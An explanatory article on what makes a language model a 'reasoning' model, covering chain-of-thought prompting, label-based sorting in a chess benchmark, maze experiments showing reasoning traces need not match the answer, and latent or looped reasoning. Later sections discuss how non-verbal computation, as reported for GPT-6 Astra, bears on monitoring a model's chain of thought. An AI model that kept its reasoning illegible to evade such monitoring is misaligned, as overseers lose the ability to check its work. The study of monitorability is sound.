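# How language models come to be classed as "reasoning" or "thinking" models

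## What a "reasoning" model is sold as doing

Companies that sell reasoning models use the term for large language models that write out intermediate working before answering. OpenAI brought the term into general use in September 2024 with its o1 model. By July 2026, *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) was calling reasoning models a standard part of new releases, though it warned against taking the word "reasoning" literally. Some developers prefer "thinking". *Reasoning*, a book chapter from the University of California, San Francisco, describes both words as metaphors for the same step.

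People who test language models often sort them into reasoning and non-reasoning groups and compare the two. The product description usually seems to settle which group a model belongs in, but that description could refer to the model's design, its training, or only the text it produces.

### Tokens, and how a model produces them

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are short pieces of text (a word, part of a word, a digit, a punctuation mark) from a fixed vocabulary. In English prose, a token is about three quarters of a word; *What exactly are "reasoning" and "thinking" models?* equates 16,000 tokens with 12,000 words. Arithmetic takes more tokens per word. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on sums, sorting and other simple tasks, and Microsoft's Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens and 195 words per response. Developers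 bill by the token, and token counts are the usual measure of how much working a model has produced.

The model itself performs one operation. Given a sequence of tokens, it yields the next one. In the notation of *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* (2025), it is a function $\mathrm{LM}: V^* \to V$, where $V$ is the vocabulary and $V^*$ the set of all token sequences. (Strictly, the network yields a probability for every token in the vocabulary and a selection rule then picks one. The notation folds the two steps together.) To get a whole response, software appends the new token to the sequence and runs the model again. For a prompt $x$, the $j$-th token of the response is

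$$y_j = \mathrm{LM}([x, y_{<j}])$$

where $y_{<j}$ stands for the response tokens so far and the square brackets join sequences end to end. Each token that the model produces therefore becomes part of the input for the next one, on the same footing as the words that the user typed. If a model writes "the cooking class lasts 9 hours" halfway through a response, that 9 is available to every later step, just as if the user had supplied it.

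### Architecture, weights, post-training and settings

Four things determine how a model responds to a given prompt, and discussions of reasoning models often run them together.

The architecture is the design of the neural network, including its layers and how they connect. In a typical description, *Evaluating the effectiveness of open-weight LLMs for multi-domain Bengali text classification* lists one small DeepSeek model as having 32 layers, 32 attention heads (the units that relate each token to earlier ones) and a hidden dimension of 4,096 (the number of values that represent each token inside the network).

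The weights are the numbers that fill this design in, about eight billion of them in that model. One fixed set of weights is a checkpoint. Training is the process that sets them. In the first and longest stage, the developer adjusts the weights $\theta$ so that the network assigns high probability to the token that actually comes next in a very large body of text, which amounts to making the sum

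$$-\sum_t \log P(x_t \mid x_{<t}; \theta)$$

as small as possible.

Post-training is everything the developer does to the weights after that. It includes fine-tuning on example responses and reinforcement learning, in which a procedure scores the model's outputs and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Post-training can change a model's behaviour a great deal without changing its architecture. DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are the standard example, and the company sells only R1 as a reasoning model. Both have 671 billion weights, about 37 billion of them active for any one token, and *A comparative benchmark of DeepSeek-R1 on the USMLE* attributes the difference between them to the training pipeline alone.

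Run-time settings are choices that the caller makes with each request, and they change no weights at all. Srivastava and colleagues keep the two apart in their notation, which in slightly simplified form is

$$\text{output} = M(\text{prompt}; \theta, \phi)$$

Here $\theta$ is again the weights, and $\phi$ holds the temperature (how random the choice of each token is), a cut-off that excludes improbable tokens, and the maximum number of tokens. Their results show that both affect accuracy. Phi-4 and Phi-4-reasoning-plus each have 14 billion weights, with different values. Phi-4 averaged 379 tokens per response and 78.9% accuracy, while Phi-4-reasoning-plus averaged 6,781 tokens and 69.5%, so the longer working did not help on these easy tasks. Changing only $\phi$, by capping responses at 1,024 tokens, cut reasoning models' accuracy from 72% to 44%. An evaluator who reports a score for "the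 model" has always tested a particular pair of $\theta$ and $\phi$.

### From asking for working to selling it

The history of reasoning models starts with the remaining input, the prompt. In January 2022, Wei, Wang and colleagues published *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, in which they changed only the examples placed before a question. Researchers usually showed the model a few questions with their answers. Wei, Wang and colleagues added the working between each question and its answer. One of their test questions concerns a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. After ordinary examples, the model answered 27. After examples with working, it wrote out 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and gave the correct answer, 9.

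The gain was large in very big models. With eight worked examples, the score of Google's 540-billion-parameter PaLM on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, rose from 17.9% to 56.9%. Models well below 100 billion parameters did not benefit and tended to produce fluent steps that made no sense. The "scratchpads" of Nye and colleagues were a forerunner of the idea. *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2022) describes them as intermediate computations, used mainly on programs.

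Wei and colleagues also ran two checks on why the method worked. In one, the model wrote a row of dots instead of its working, which gave it extra tokens with no content. In the other, it wrote the working after the answer. Neither did noticeably better than ordinary prompting. This fits the account of generation above, in which written steps can help only if they contain something useful and come before the answer.

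A few months later Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, dropped the examples. They added the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the question, and the accuracy of an OpenAI model of the time rose from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. They found no gain on commonsense questions. Their procedure called the model twice. The first call produced the working. The second gave the model the question, the working and a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" to complete. The output already had two parts, the working and the answer, which the experimenters linked through the second prompt.

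On 12 September 2024, OpenAI released o1-preview and the smaller o1-mini, which work through problems step by step without being asked to. OpenAI (2024) called them reasoning models, "designed to spend more time thinking before they respond", and said it would also continue developing its GPT series. In a companion research post, *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), OpenAI attributed the behaviour to reinforcement learning on the model's chain of thought, and reported that accuracy rose both with more of this training and with more time spent on each question. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, published the same day, Willison suggested that the new models could be seen as a specialised extension of the "think step by step" trick. OpenAI's later advice to customers supports this view. In *Reasoning best practices*, OpenAI advises them to leave such instructions out because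 they are unnecessary and sometimes make results worse.

The product announcement from that launch gave scores of 13% for GPT-4o and 83% for "the reasoning model" on a qualifying exam for the mathematical olympiad. In the research post, those figures match a majority vote over 64 attempts at each problem, and the 83% belongs to the full o1, which customers could not yet use. With a single attempt at each problem, o1 solved 74%, o1-preview (the model on sale that day) solved 44.6%, and GPT-4o solved about 12%. Both o1 models improved on GPT-4o by any of these measures, but "the reasoning model" already covered two checkpoints and two ways of running them.

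OpenAI also decided not to show o1's working, and gave users a model-generated summary instead. On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, claiming performance "on par with OpenAI-o1" and crediting large-scale reinforcement learning in post-training (DeepSeek, 2025). It put the weights online under the permissive MIT licence and offered the model through a "DeepThink" option on its chat site, where users could watch the working appear. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), published in *Nature* that September, gives the full account.

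The sales pitch has since widened from hard mathematics and code to planning, tool use and recovery from ambiguous instructions. OpenAI now lists these in its developer guide as benefits of reasoning tokens, which a model generates while working towards an answer. A response may contain from a few hundred to tens of thousands of these tokens. Customers cannot read them but pay for them at the rate for output tokens.

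### The two parts of an output

The definition in *Effectively Controlling Reasoning Models through Thinking Intervention* makes the product description exact. Given a prompt $x$, the model first generates reasoning tokens $r_1, \dots, r_k$, each from the prompt and the reasoning so far:

$$r_i = \mathrm{LM}([x, r_{<i}])$$

It then generates answer tokens $y_1, \dots, y_m$, each from the prompt, the whole of the reasoning, and the answer so far:

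$$y_j = \mathrm{LM}([x, r, y_{<j}])$$

The tokens $r$ form the reasoning section of the output, and the tokens $y$ form the answer section. The function $\mathrm{LM}$ is the same in both lines because the same network, with the same weights, generates both sections one token at a time, with no separate component for reasoning. The boundary between the sections is a marker in the token sequence, which surrounding software can use to hide or collapse the reasoning.

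The equations are hard to use for sorting models because they describe the form of an output, and a model can produce that form because it was trained to or because someone asked for it. If a conventional model, with no reasoning section, starts its answer by working through the problem, those early tokens belong to $y$ by the definition, yet they influence the final answer in the same way $r$ would. The two-call procedure of Kojima and colleagues also fits the formula, with the working from the first call in place of $r$.

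The definition also slightly simplifies how current products work. According to OpenAI's guide, some recent models can generate visible text before and between stretches of reasoning, so $r$ and $y$ may alternate several times within one response.

A word problem from *Token-Budget-Aware LLM Reasoning* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2024) shows what the first part does. Peyton has plans after work every weekday: yoga on Monday for one hour, a cooking class on Tuesday for nine times as long, a cheese tasting on Wednesday for 30 minutes, a museum tour on Thursday for half as long as the cooking class, and errands on Friday for two hours. Han and colleagues asked GPT-4o-mini for the total time both ways.

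| | Working ($r$) | Answer ($y$) | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered directly | none | 12.5 hours (wrong) | 15 |
| Answered in two parts | 1; 9 × 1 = 9; 0.5; 0.5 × 9 = 4.5; 2; then 1 + 9 + 0.5 + 4.5 + 2 = 17 | 17 hours (right) | 258 |

The wrong answer happens to equal the total without the museum tour, the only item that depends on an earlier result. Once the 9 is written down, the 4.5 is an easy next step. Writing out the steps takes about seventeen times as many tokens.

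GPT-4o-mini belongs to the line of models that OpenAI contrasts with its reasoning models, and it wrote out its working only because the prompt asked for it. Strictly speaking, then, the middle column of the second row is the start of an ordinary answer, and the reader supplies the split into $r$ and $y$. Models like o1 write out working without being asked, even when there is hardly anything to work out. *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports the response of QwQ-32B-Preview, an early reasoning model from Alibaba, to the sum in the title. The model reached 5 after 39 tokens but produced 901 in total, solving the sum thirteen times, once with Roman numerals. On this question, such models used on average 1,953% more tokens than conventional ones, or about twenty times as many.

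### Fifty models and two groups

Models in pairs such as o1 and GPT-4o, or R1 and V3, are easy to classify because the developer's description, the training and the form of the output all support the same classification. Evaluators usually have to classify other models too. *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025) tested more than fifty models by having them play chess against an opponent that picks legal moves at random. Its main comparison puts 15 models in the reasoning group and 29 in the other. On average, the reasoning models won 45.4% of their games and the others won 0.7%.

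They classed a model as reasoning-enhanced if it had "a separate space for thinking", such as a dedicated tag ahead of the response, "indicating special training for reasoning". This is a sensible rule, and it contains two criteria. The first is a feature of the output format, which anyone with access to the format can check. It is supposed to indicate the second, a fact about training that most developers describe only in outline. A different team might have used the developer's own description, the architecture, the mode each model was run in, or whether the transcripts contained written-out working. These criteria would put some of the fifty models in different groups, and moving a model from one group to the other changes both averages.

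## Sorting models by what their developers call them

In the body of their chess paper, Kolasani and colleagues class a model as reasoning-enhanced if it has a separate space for thinking. An appendix instead goes by advertising, and counts a model if its developer specifically describes it as "reasoning" (OpenAI's word) or "thinking" (Anthropic's and Google's), however little the developer discloses about how it built the model. Under this second rule, the two-part output is only the visible sign of the category.

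Under the appendix rule, the reasoning group includes all of OpenAI's "o" models (such as o1, o3 and o4-mini), Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Thinking, xAI's Grok 3 Mini, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1. The format rule in the main text would probably give the same list, but applying it requires different evidence. Anyone who runs R1 can see the tags around its reasoning section. OpenAI hides the reasoning of its o models, so an evaluator has only the company's description and a bill for reasoning tokens. Ten of the fifteen ranked entries in the reasoning group are OpenAI models, some of them the same model at different effort settings, so for most of the group even the format rule depends on what the developer reports.

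### Thirty games against a random player

Each model played black against the random-move program. On its turn it could request the board, request a list of legal moves, or make a move. Only checkmate counted as a win. A model lost if the program checkmated it, if it failed three times to give a valid action, or if it used up ten exchanges without moving. A game that reached 100 moves was a draw.

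The reasoning models won 45.4% of their games on average, compared with 0.7% for the others. Failures to follow instructions ended 24.4% of the reasoning models' games and 71.9% of the others'.

Kolasani and colleagues present these as averages over the 44 entries that scored above zero, but the paper's full results do not match. Averaging the rows for those 44 entries gives instruction failures of about 9% and 41%, and a win rate of a little over half for the reasoning group. Including the 35 entries that scored zero, all of which lost every game through instruction failures, gives roughly the published figures. Those 35 include Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking and Alibaba's QwQ-32B, both labelled as reasoning models. The gap between the groups is wide either way.

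It is not a clean split, though. The study ranks models by a score called Win/Loss:

$$\text{Win/Loss} = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\text{wins} - \text{losses}}{\text{games}}\right) + \frac{1}{2}$$

A model that draws every game scores 50%. In its 30 games R1 won 7 and lost 18, which gives ½ × (7 − 18)/30 + ½, or about 32%. The same sum for the two lowest entries in the reasoning group and the two highest in the other looks like this:

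| Model | Reasoning label | Wins | Draws | Losses | Win/Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | yes | 7 | 5 | 18 | 31.7% |
| o3-mini (low effort) | yes | 3 | 16 | 11 | 36.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Max | no | 0 | 29 | 1 | 48.3% |
| GPT-4o (November 2024) | no | 1 | 27 | 2 | 48.3% |

In the full results, which include extra games for many models, thirteen unlabelled models finish above both R1 and o3-mini (low).

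Counting only wins would reverse the order in the table. Qwen2.5-Max never won a game; it shuffled its pieces legally until the move limit. R1 and o3-mini lost only through instruction failures, never by checkmate. Kolasani and colleagues also combined R1 with GPT-4.1 models, which weighed its suggestions and issued the commands. The score rose from 32.3% to 62.9%, and every game reached a natural end. R1's low score therefore has more to do with the command format than with chess.

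All of these models are old now, but the study is still useful as an example of sorting models by label. The strongest model it rated against a chess engine, o3 at low effort, reached 758 on chess.com's scale, where the average user has 611. chessbenchllm's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, an independent table on a different scale, puts Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, released in November 2026, at 2,243 after 13 games.

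### The case for trusting the label

Kolasani and colleagues do not argue for their rule at any length. The natural defence of it would go something like this:

1. Evaluators want to group models by how developers trained them, and most developers do not disclose that.
2. Each developer knows how it trained its own models.
3. A developer calls a model "reasoning" or "thinking" when it has trained the model to work through problems before answering, and not otherwise.
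4. Different developers use the words for the same thing.

If all four hold, sorting by label is nearly as good as sorting by training.

Most developers say little about their methods. Kolasani and colleagues note that they generally mention reinforcement learning and extra computation at run time, in varying detail (DeepSeek is the main exception among the companies in the study). A developer almost certainly knows what it did, but its knowledge may cover only its own stage of the work. DeepSeek built its R1-Distill-Qwen models on weights that Alibaba had trained, so it can vouch only for the fine-tuning it added.

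The chess study contains a counterexample to the claim that labels follow training. It places Claude 3.7 Sonnet Thinking, which scored 62.2%, in the reasoning group and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored 40.5%, in the other. Both have the same weights and therefore the same training. Anthropic sells the model with thinking as an option, and the label shows whether the caller turned it on.

Alibaba's Qwen3-30B models are hard to sort by label even though the company publishes separate "Instruct" and "Thinking" checkpoints, because both write out their working. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) treats the first as non-reasoning and the second as reasoning, but analyses reasoning traces from both, using 34 responses from each. The pair suited the analysis partly because the traces were of comparable length.

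Annotators who classified the traces in that analysis often disagreed, which is one reason evaluators might prefer a label to their own reading of transcripts. Cohen's κ, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.29 for the Thinking model and 0.15 for the Instruct model, and a revised scheme raised the Thinking model's figure only to 0.48. Product labels are public and free to look up, and a second team using the same product pages should arrive at the same list.

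Companies have an obvious reason to stretch the word, however. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, the AI researcher Subbarao Kambhampati complains that companies and universities have a habit of claiming abilities now because they may become real later. "That is investment," he says, not science. This motive doesn't show that companies mislabel their models, and the chess results suggest that the label is more than marketing, since all thirteen entries that scored above 50% in the full results carry it.

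*ReasoningFlow* (Lee, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best support for a shared meaning across developers. It turns 1,260 traces of written working from five models into graphs that show how each step relates to the others, for example as a check on an earlier step or as a new assumption. Three of the five models carry the reasoning label: QwQ-32B from Alibaba, R1 from DeepSeek and GPT-oss-120B from OpenAI. The traces from these three models had similar structures, even though they were built on different base models and may have shared no post-training data.

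Models with similar structure can differ in how much working they produce and in their results. In the chess study, Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 435 tokens per move and o4-mini at high effort averaged 5,695. The labelled models ranged from Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking, which lost every game, to o3 at medium effort, which won every game. No shared standard sets how much a model must do to be called a "reasoning" or "thinking" model.

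The names also change quickly. Google put "Thinking" in the name of a Gemini 2.0 model but left it out of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Kolasani and colleagues rightly still count as a reasoning model. In 2024, OpenAI set its o models apart from the GPT series. In 2026, when Quanta Magazine put criticisms of reasoning models to Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, he pointed to GPT-5.5 in response. An evaluator who had learned in 2025 that "o" marks a reasoning model and "GPT" does not would now misclassify OpenAI's models. A list of labelled models therefore needs a date and a record of what the developer said about each model, as well as its name.

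### A product, a training method or an ability

Some of the confusion arises because "reasoning model" can refer to a product category, a training procedure or a mental ability, and people switch between these meanings without noticing.

As a product category, "reasoning model" means any model that its developer calls one, so the developer's label is enough to classify a model. The chess paper's appendix uses the term this way.

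"Reasoning model" can be a factual claim about a model's post-training, though writers differ on which procedure they mean. Bergmann, in *What is a reasoning model?*, a page for IBM's customers, defines one as a language model that a developer has fine-tuned to break complex problems into smaller steps before giving its final output. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) describes models trained by reinforcement learning to generate a long trace before the answer. The R1-Distill models meet only the first definition, because DeepSeek fine-tuned them on examples that R1 had written and did not apply reinforcement learning to them directly.

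As a mental ability, reasoning is what the ordinary English word suggests, and here the disagreement is sharp. Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, observes that researchers tend to define reasoning as thinking in a logical and systematic way, and then apply the word to any output in a certain format. If a model were logical, Højer argues, rewording a problem without changing its logic should hardly affect $\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x)$, the probabilities that the model gives to the next token after a context $x$. For any such rewording $t$,

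$$V\big(\kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid x),\ \kappa_\theta(\cdot \mid t(x))\big) \le \epsilon$$

where $V$ measures the distance between two sets of probabilities and $\epsilon$ is small. Nothing in the training objective enforces this, and experiments have repeatedly caught models breaking it. Højer would drop "reasoning" for the statistical term "inference".

This seems to prove less than intended. The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman showed that people also change their answers when someone rewords a problem, and hardly anyone concludes that people never reason. Even if training does not guarantee logical consistency, how much consistency a given model has learned is still an open question.

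A related objection, from *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025), is that a model produces "fire" after "smoke" because the two words occur together in its training text, whereas a person infers that something is burning. This does not help sort models, since it applies equally to R1 and V3, though it may well be right about where the association comes from.

Other critics have pointed to the models' failures. "The Illusion of Thinking", a 2025 paper from Apple, reported that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed once puzzles passed a certain complexity. *The rise of reasoning machines*, an essay in the newsletter Interconnects, replied that individual failures cannot prove that an ability is absent. Bubeck told Quanta Magazine that the collapse came from a training quirk in models that are now obsolete. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved the unit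 distance problem, a famous open question in mathematics, which weakens arguments based on what these models cannot do. The more interesting dispute is over whether the models' written working does what it appears to do.

### What happens when the working is about a different problem

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers should stop calling the text a model writes before its answer "reasoning" or "thinking". They accept that this text improves accuracy, but object to the assumption that a person can read it as an explanation of the answer. They cite one of their own studies, in which people who saw a model's working, or a summary of it, became more likely to accept wrong answers.

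Their main evidence comes from Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Semantics*. R1 is hard to test directly because it writes pages of loose English, in which a reader can find almost any line of thought. Valmeekam and colleagues instead had a model find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid, a task where a program could check every step. The model's working was a log from A\*, a standard search algorithm. The log records each cell the algorithm considers, the distance travelled to reach it, and an estimate of the distance left.

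The researchers trained small models (about 380 million parameters) from scratch on 500,000 mazes each. One model saw only mazes and their solutions. Another also saw the correct A\* log between each maze and its solution. A third saw each maze with a log from an unrelated maze, followed by the correct solution. The training mazes came from Wilson's algorithm, which produces no loops. The researchers then tested the models on 1,000 new mazes of each of several types, including depth-first mazes, which have long corridors, and "drunkard's walk" mazes, which look like open caves.

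| Training data | Wilson mazes solved | Depth-first mazes solved | Drunkard's walk mazes solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions only | 10.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| Correct logs | 79.9% | 54.0% | 0.0% |
| Swapped logs | 83.3% | 52.6% | 11.7% |

The model did much better when it had a log to write, and it barely mattered whether the log was about the right maze. The model trained on swapped logs never produced a valid log, even when its solution was correct. In a smaller experiment that mixed correct and swapped logs, accuracy fell but recovered when nearly all the logs were swapped. Valmeekam and colleagues suggest that a consistent pattern in the training data matters more than its meaning.

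The researchers then applied the kind of reinforcement learning that developers use for reasoning models, which rewards correct solutions regardless of the working. One model had been trained on correct logs for another type of maze. Its share of correct solutions on that type rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of those solutions with a valid log fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

As for why irrelevant working should help at all, Kambhampati and colleagues offer a guess. For a task $T$ there may be some extra text $A$ that makes a model more likely to solve it:

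$$P\big(\mathrm{LLM}(T + A)\ \text{solves}\ T\big) > P\big(\mathrm{LLM}(T)\ \text{solves}\ T\big)$$

Kojima and colleagues found one such text, "Let's think step by step", by hand. Post-training might teach a model to find its own text for each task, and that text wouldn't have to make sense to a reader.

The maze experiments show that meaningless working can raise accuracy, and that a right answer does not prove the working is valid. This is not enough to conclude that a large commercial model's working is meaningless, because the maze models were trained only on mazes and logs. A commercial model is trained on much of the internet, where the words "so the total is 17" usually do accompany a total of 17. Valmeekam and colleagues got broadly similar results when they fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen3-8B on the same mazes, which makes the comparison with commercial models a little closer.

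### Evidence from larger models

Several experiments in 2026 on models that people actually use suggest that the content of the working matters, though perhaps not in the way a reader would expect.

Wang (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, sampled 25 models repeatedly on the same questions and paired shorter and longer responses that followed the same plan. The extra tokens left accuracy essentially unchanged for every model that had learned to reason through its own training rather than by copying another model. Where longer working did help, the gain was associated with passages that checked earlier steps, which is some evidence against the idea that any filler improves accuracy.

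*Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) took finished working from three models and damaged it in various ways before asking for the answer. Shuffling the lines lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point. In mathematical working, masking all the ordinary words raised accuracy by 4.7 points. Masking the digits reduced it to zero. The models evidently used the numbers and relied little on the argument around them. But masking the digits also hid the final answer wherever the working had already stated it, so the experiment partly measured whether a model can copy out a result.

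*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) compares how strongly models respond to their own working when it is intact and when it is shuffled. For R1 the gap was between 7 and 19 percentage points, depending on the task, which the paper takes as confirmation that R1 processes the content of its steps. The paper's threshold is 7 points, and each result rests on 50 questions, so the lower end of the range is not very secure.

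*State over Tokens* (Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues, 2025) offers a way to reconcile these findings. It describes a person who has to solve a problem on a whiteboard but loses all memory every ten seconds and can add only one word before each reset. Only what is on the board carries over. The person would write down useful intermediate results but leave out most of the calculation behind them, and might use private abbreviations that would mislead a visitor. On this view, reasoning tokens are the model's stored state. Altering them changes what the model does next, but they need not explain how it reached its answer.

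The same paper gives the example of a program that computes the sequence 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42 from its own earlier outputs. The program needs every one of those numbers, but the list doesn't explain how it got to 42. The program could also store each number with 10 added and subtract the 10 when reading it back. It would still work correctly, but an observer would see 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52 and draw the wrong conclusions.

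Levy and colleagues count anything a model writes before its final answer as reasoning tokens, whether the model learned to write it in training or a user asked for it. By that definition, GPT-4o-mini stores state in the same way as o1 when a prompt tells it to add up Peyton's week. Whether or not this is called reasoning, the same judgment applies to both models, but OpenAI sells only o1 as a reasoning model.

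## Sorting by architecture or by training, and what developers disclose

Product descriptions change with the marketing, but a checkpoint's architecture and training history are fixed, so these seem a more reliable basis for sorting models. Architecture is easier to look up, because a developer that publishes weights must also publish the design for others to run the model. If reasoning models had a design feature that other models lacked, evaluators could use it to classify models without relying on product pages.

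### One network, three reasoning models

No architectural feature seems to separate reasoning models from other language models. DeepSeek trained R1 and V3 from the same pre-trained weights, V3-Base, so they have the same architecture. Its smaller R1-Distill models use the architectures of Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama models. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) trained OLMo 3.1 Think and OLMo 3.1 Instruct from a shared base model, but only Think is labeled a reasoning model.

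Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B is an even clearer case, because three separate projects turned it into a reasoning model. In *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) tested the three resulting models and the base model on MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Model | Training after text prediction | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B (base) | none | 61.0% |
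| R1-Distill-32B | fine-tuning on R1's outputs | 97.5% |
| Open-Reasoner-Zero-32B | reinforcement learning | 95.8% |
| QwQ-32B | fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 98.3% |

Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary chat model, has this network as well.

Reasoning models also vary widely in size and architecture. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, lists twelve from nine developers, ranging from 7 billion to 685 billion parameters where the developer gives a figure. Six are dense networks, which use all their weights for every token. The other six are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token (5.1 billion out of 117 billion in OpenAI's GPT-oss-120B). Nvidia's Nemotron-Nano-9B, which Young counts as dense, replaces part of the usual transformer design with another kind of layer, called Mamba. So a reasoning model doesn't need any particular design, and none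 of these designs is enough to make a model a reasoning model.

### Working that never becomes text

All of these models work through problems in words. In an ordinary network, each token passes once through a fixed stack of layers, so the model has to write out intermediate steps and read them back when one pass is not enough. Researchers have built networks that avoid this limit, and architecture might matter more in classifying them.

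Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues described one approach in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024). At the end of each pass, a network holds a vector $h_t$, a long list of numbers from which it computes the probabilities for the next token. Normally, software picks a token $y_t$, and the network looks up that token's own vector $E(y_t)$ as the next input. Hao and colleagues' method, Coconut, skips the word for a set number of steps:

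$$\text{next input} = \begin{cases} h_t & \text{while working} \\ E(y_t) & \text{while answering} \end{cases}$$

A token records one choice from a vocabulary of perhaps 50,000, while $h_t$ can hold several unfinished possibilities at once. The researchers first trained GPT-2, a small model, on written steps, then replaced the steps with vectors a few at a time. On the school word problems in GSM8K, using vectors raised the score from 16.5% with no working to 34.1%, but written steps did better, at 42.9%.

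The other approach is to run some of the layers several times before producing each token. Researchers call this recurrent depth, or a looped transformer. In Huginn, a 3.5-billion-parameter model that Geiping and colleagues described in 2025, the first layers turn the input into a vector $e$. The looped block then starts from a random state $s_0$ and repeatedly updates it:

$$s_i = R(e, s_{i-1}), \qquad i = 1, \dots, n$$

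The last layers turn $s_n$ into token probabilities. Raising $n$ increases the computation per token without adding weights or text. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Huginn can make use of 64 loops. Later models have used fewer. According to a literature summary that the post's author had an AI model write, Ouro uses four and Loopie, the largest looped model in the academic literature, uses two.

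There is a fairly good case for counting Coconut as a reasoning model even though no reasoning text appears. It uses one stretch of steps for working and a later stretch for the answer, so its output has the structure of $r$ followed by $y$, except that $r$ consists of vectors. An evaluator who looked for a reasoning section would find nothing to read and would probably misclassify the model.

Looping is a weaker basis for classing a model as a reasoning model. A looped network can do extra work on any token, and it has no separate stage for working through a problem. According to the LessWrong post, monitoring a 32-layer network that loops twice is not inherently harder than monitoring a 64-layer network that runs once. If hidden computation made the looped network a reasoning model, it would also make the 64-layer network one, along with every sufficiently deep chat model. Hidden computation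 is a matter of degree, so there is no obvious place to draw a line.

A commenter on *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?* reported reading off a token after each loop of Ouro-2.6B. For more than 95% of tokens, the token never changed between loops, and many of the changes that did occur were only to phrasing. These results don't look much like a hidden monologue, though they come from one person's experiment on a small model.

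### What OpenAI has said about GPT-6 Astra

The question became practical at the start of September 2026, when the technology publication The Information reported that OpenAI had used recurrent depth in GPT-6 Astra. Kahn (2026) wrote in the Fortune article *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* that the method applies to part of the network and makes the model more efficient. Kahn added that part of the model's chain of thought is therefore not in natural language. That description may be misleading because, according to the LessWrong post, a looped transformer passes nothing from one token to the next that an ordinary transformer doesn't, so the extra computation happens within single tokens.

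Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded on X that the depth of the computation in its current frontier models, "including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4". According to Kahn, OpenAI researchers also said that the company had limited looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, and Pachocki promised more detail about the architecture later. The LessWrong post's author guesses at three or four loops. Pachocki's figure is consistent with that guess, but also with a somewhat deeper network that has no loops.

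OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, published on 3 September 2026, explains the model's reasoning in terms of training. OpenAI writes that it uses reinforcement learning to train its reasoning models to reason, and that they can produce a long internal chain of thought before responding. By OpenAI's account, Astra is a reasoning model in the same sense as o1, regardless of its architecture.

The card also reports a result that makes it harder to sort models by whether they write out their working. The UK AI Security Institute tested Astra on mathematics problems without a chain of thought. It measured the difficulty the model could handle as a time horizon, which is based on how long problems take people. Astra's horizon was 30.9 minutes, compared with 3.6 minutes for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra evidently needs no reasoning section for much of the mathematics that would have required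 one in earlier models.

It isn't clear how much of this gain comes from the architecture. Pachocki (2026), in *An Alien Mind*, credits improved pretraining (the first, text-prediction stage) with making models "much smarter even without using verbalized reasoning at all". OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without writing out their steps when the base model has lower perplexity (it predicts text better), and that some architectural changes also help. Either could account for Astra's result. An evaluator could use such findings to rank models by how much they can do without writing out their steps, but a ranking doesn't divide them into two groups.

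### How DeepSeek trained R1

If R1 and V3 differ only in training, the natural next step is to sort by training. The procedure that most people have in mind is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Bhaskar, Ye and Chen (2025), in *Language Models that Think, Chat Better*, set it beside the older method of reinforcement learning from human feedback. In the older method, the model responds to a prompt, and a second model, trained on people's preferences, scores the response. RLVR replaces that second model with a check against a known answer $y^*$. The model usually also writes reasoning $r$ before its answer $y$. The developer then adjusts the weights $\theta$ to maximise

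$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\ \mathbb{E}_{(r,\,y)\sim \mathrm{LM}_\theta(x)}\big[\mathbf{1}\{y = y^*\}\big]$$

which is just the average share of correct answers. For code, the check might be a set of tests that the program has to pass. The reasoning $r$ does not appear inside the brackets. Nobody grades it, and the model learns to write whatever working tends to come before correct answers.

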